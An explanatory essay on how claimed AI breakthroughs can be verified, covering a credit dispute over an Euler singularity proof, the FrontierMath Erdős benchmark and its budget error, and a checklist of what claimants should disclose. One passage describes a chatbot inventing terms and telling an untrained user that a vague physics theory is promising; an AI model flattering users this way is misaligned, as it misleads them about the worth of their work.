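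The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem but hadn't yet published their work. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, but the company says those prompts couldn't have influenced its model.

The two accounts may be less contradictory than they sound. A research team that hears a rumour that a certain approach is working knows where to spend its computing budget, even if it never sees any of the proof. OpenAI could have heard such a rumour without seeing any unpublished work, or its agents may have found the approach independently.

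The formal proof can't show which of these happened. Dated drafts could show when Buckmaster and Alpöge had the method, but not whether anyone at OpenAI knew about it. To find that out, an investigator would need the instructions OpenAI gave its agents, its staff's messages from the time, and records of what happened to data from the coding tool. OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence. Alpöge works for one of OpenAI's main competitors, so both sides have commercial interests.

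Whether people supplied the method affects how we should judge the model, as well as who gets credit. If they did, the agents still did a great deal of difficult mathematics, but the proof would be weaker evidence that a model can choose a good approach to a famous problem by itself.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up without outside force, again with extensive help from AI. Tao's post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) describes the proof, and a computer can check this one too. The proof makes it more plausible that they had a powerful method of their own in September, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew about that method.

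### What FrontierMath Erdős can establish

A benchmark can avoid many of these arguments because its organisers, not the AI company, choose the problems and run the model. FrontierMath Erdős does this for research mathematics with 68 open conjectures, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

Bloom had criticised the use of his list of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, because many of the problems were obscure and had easy solutions. For the benchmark, he chose the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting out of 652 open ones. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. He admits that the choice is personal. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and a single new insight might conceivably solve all seven.

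The two conjectures that Astra settled cost $218 and $247, and each took it about 15 or 16 hours. It also settled a third, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it cost $405. That was Erdős's first problem on the list, which dates from 1931. Take n positive whole numbers, none larger than N, such that every selection of them has a different total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, for example, with n = 4 and N = 8. Erdős conjectured that N can never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists: for any ε > 0, there are sets with

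N ≤ ε · 2ⁿ

A mistake in the budget made the $405 solution possible. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the benchmark's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. When the software stopped an attempt at $300, Astra had spent between $545 and $572 at its true prices. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at those prices. But the software had shown Astra the wrong remaining budget during the attempts, and the model might otherwise have used its budget differently. Readers know about the problem only because the benchmark's builders reported it.

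They reported further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which they did not count toward the score. Across all its attempts, Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. It succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture and all four at another, but in only one of three attempts at each of two others. It failed to settle 56 of the remaining conjectures in two to five attempts each. So Astra solves a few of these problems very reliably, and extra money and attempts helped with only a few more.

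The benchmark's procedure closes four of the five gaps in the evidence. Every failure counts towards the score, every model has the same budget, nobody helps during an attempt, and all the models face the same problems. The procedure only partly closes the fifth gap, overlap with earlier work. No complete proof of any of the conjectures was known in August 2026, so a model couldn't have remembered one, but it could still succeed with a small change to a published method.

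This also allows a comparison between models, which the October release does not. Under the same conditions, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while two earlier OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. Comparing Astra's 3% with the internal model's 6% or 9% would be meaningless, because the problems were different and were selected differently.

The benchmark probably underestimates what models can do in mathematics. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument uses known results that nobody has formalized yet. It also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture is equivalent to a famous open problem, though mathematicians would value that result. The scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the best models may already do better. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that a perfect score wouldn't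 show that a model can find good questions.

### Fields where no computer can check the answer

Some mathematical answers can be checked without a formal proof, because the problem asks for an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to test. Two other benchmarks of open problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, use such problems. These tests can be less decisive than a proof, and in July 2026 FrontierMath's organisers removed two problems because its checking software might not recognise a correct solution. They also estimate that 10% to 40% of their problems have no solution of the required kind, so no model can score on those.

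In experimental science, an outsider can repeat the work, but it may take months and a well-equipped laboratory. José Penadés's team spent several years on its hypothesis about bacterial DNA, and much of that time went to experiments. One successful experiment rarely settles a question, because the result may be due to chance or have another explanation. A prediction is more convincing if researchers publish it before the experiment and it is precise enough that a lucky guess is unlikely.

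Some questions have no decisive test. If a model proposes a new explanation for why a medieval city declined, historians can check that the documents it cites exist and support its claims, but they may disagree for decades about whether the explanation is right. Similarly, a company that follows a model's business plan and does well can't repeat the year without the plan to see whether it helped.

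The five gaps matter in all these fields. A laboratory can publish how many of a model's hypotheses failed, and a historian can publish the prompts. But in mathematics, readers can be sure of a result even when the company reveals nothing about how it got it. If a company announced a breakthrough in history, readers would have to trust it about both the result and the method.

### Breakthroughs outside the user's expertise

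Anyone with a chatbot can now produce something that looks like a research paper. Mathematicians have long received supposed proofs of famous conjectures from strangers, and Tao mentions a steady stream of emails about the Riemann hypothesis. Many of these proofs were badly written, which made them easier to dismiss. AI-written mathematics has almost perfect spelling, grammar and formatting, so a reader may have to study the argument itself to see that it is wrong.

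The Erdős problems website has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Tao thinks many are likely to be correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has yet volunteered to check and vouch for them. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs have admitted they aren't qualified to do so.

People without training can produce correct results, as Liam Price did when he solved an Erdős problem. Specialists could accept his solution because the question was precise and they knew what a proof would have to contain.

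Many other supposed breakthroughs are too vague to check. Someone with no background in physics might spend a month talking to a chatbot about a theory that unites gravity and consciousness. The chatbot invents terms, writes equations and says the idea is promising. If the theory never predicts anything measurable, a physicist can't show that it is false, and its inventor may take this as a sign that it is right. Asking the same chatbot to evaluate the theory doesn't verify it, and another model may well make the same mistakes.

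The inventor could instead try to extract one claim that might turn out to be false. In mathematics, this could be a theorem in Lean that uses only standard definitions. In physics, it could be a number that differs from what existing theories predict, and in computing, a program that solves a known problem faster. If neither the inventor nor the chatbot can produce such a claim, an expert has nothing to verify yet.

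### What a checkable claim must disclose

AGMAI wrote its recommendations for companies that release mathematics, but most of them would work in other fields. Together with the five gaps, they suggest a short list of what someone should publish with a claimed AI discovery:

- the exact claim, including the formal statement and definitions if there is a formal proof
- the full proof, data or code, so that other people can repeat the check
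- the model's name and version, and the tools it could use
- the prompts and everything people contributed, including edits to the final text
- how they chose the problem, and how many similar problems the model failed to solve
- the time and cost, with failed attempts included
- the closest earlier work they found, and how they searched for it
- who checked the result, what they checked and whether they work for the company

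Outsiders can verify the first two items if the field allows it. The number of failures is much harder to verify, because a company could leave some out and nobody would know. The company can make its count more credible by publishing the problems before it runs the model, or by letting someone else choose the problems and run the model, as First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős do.
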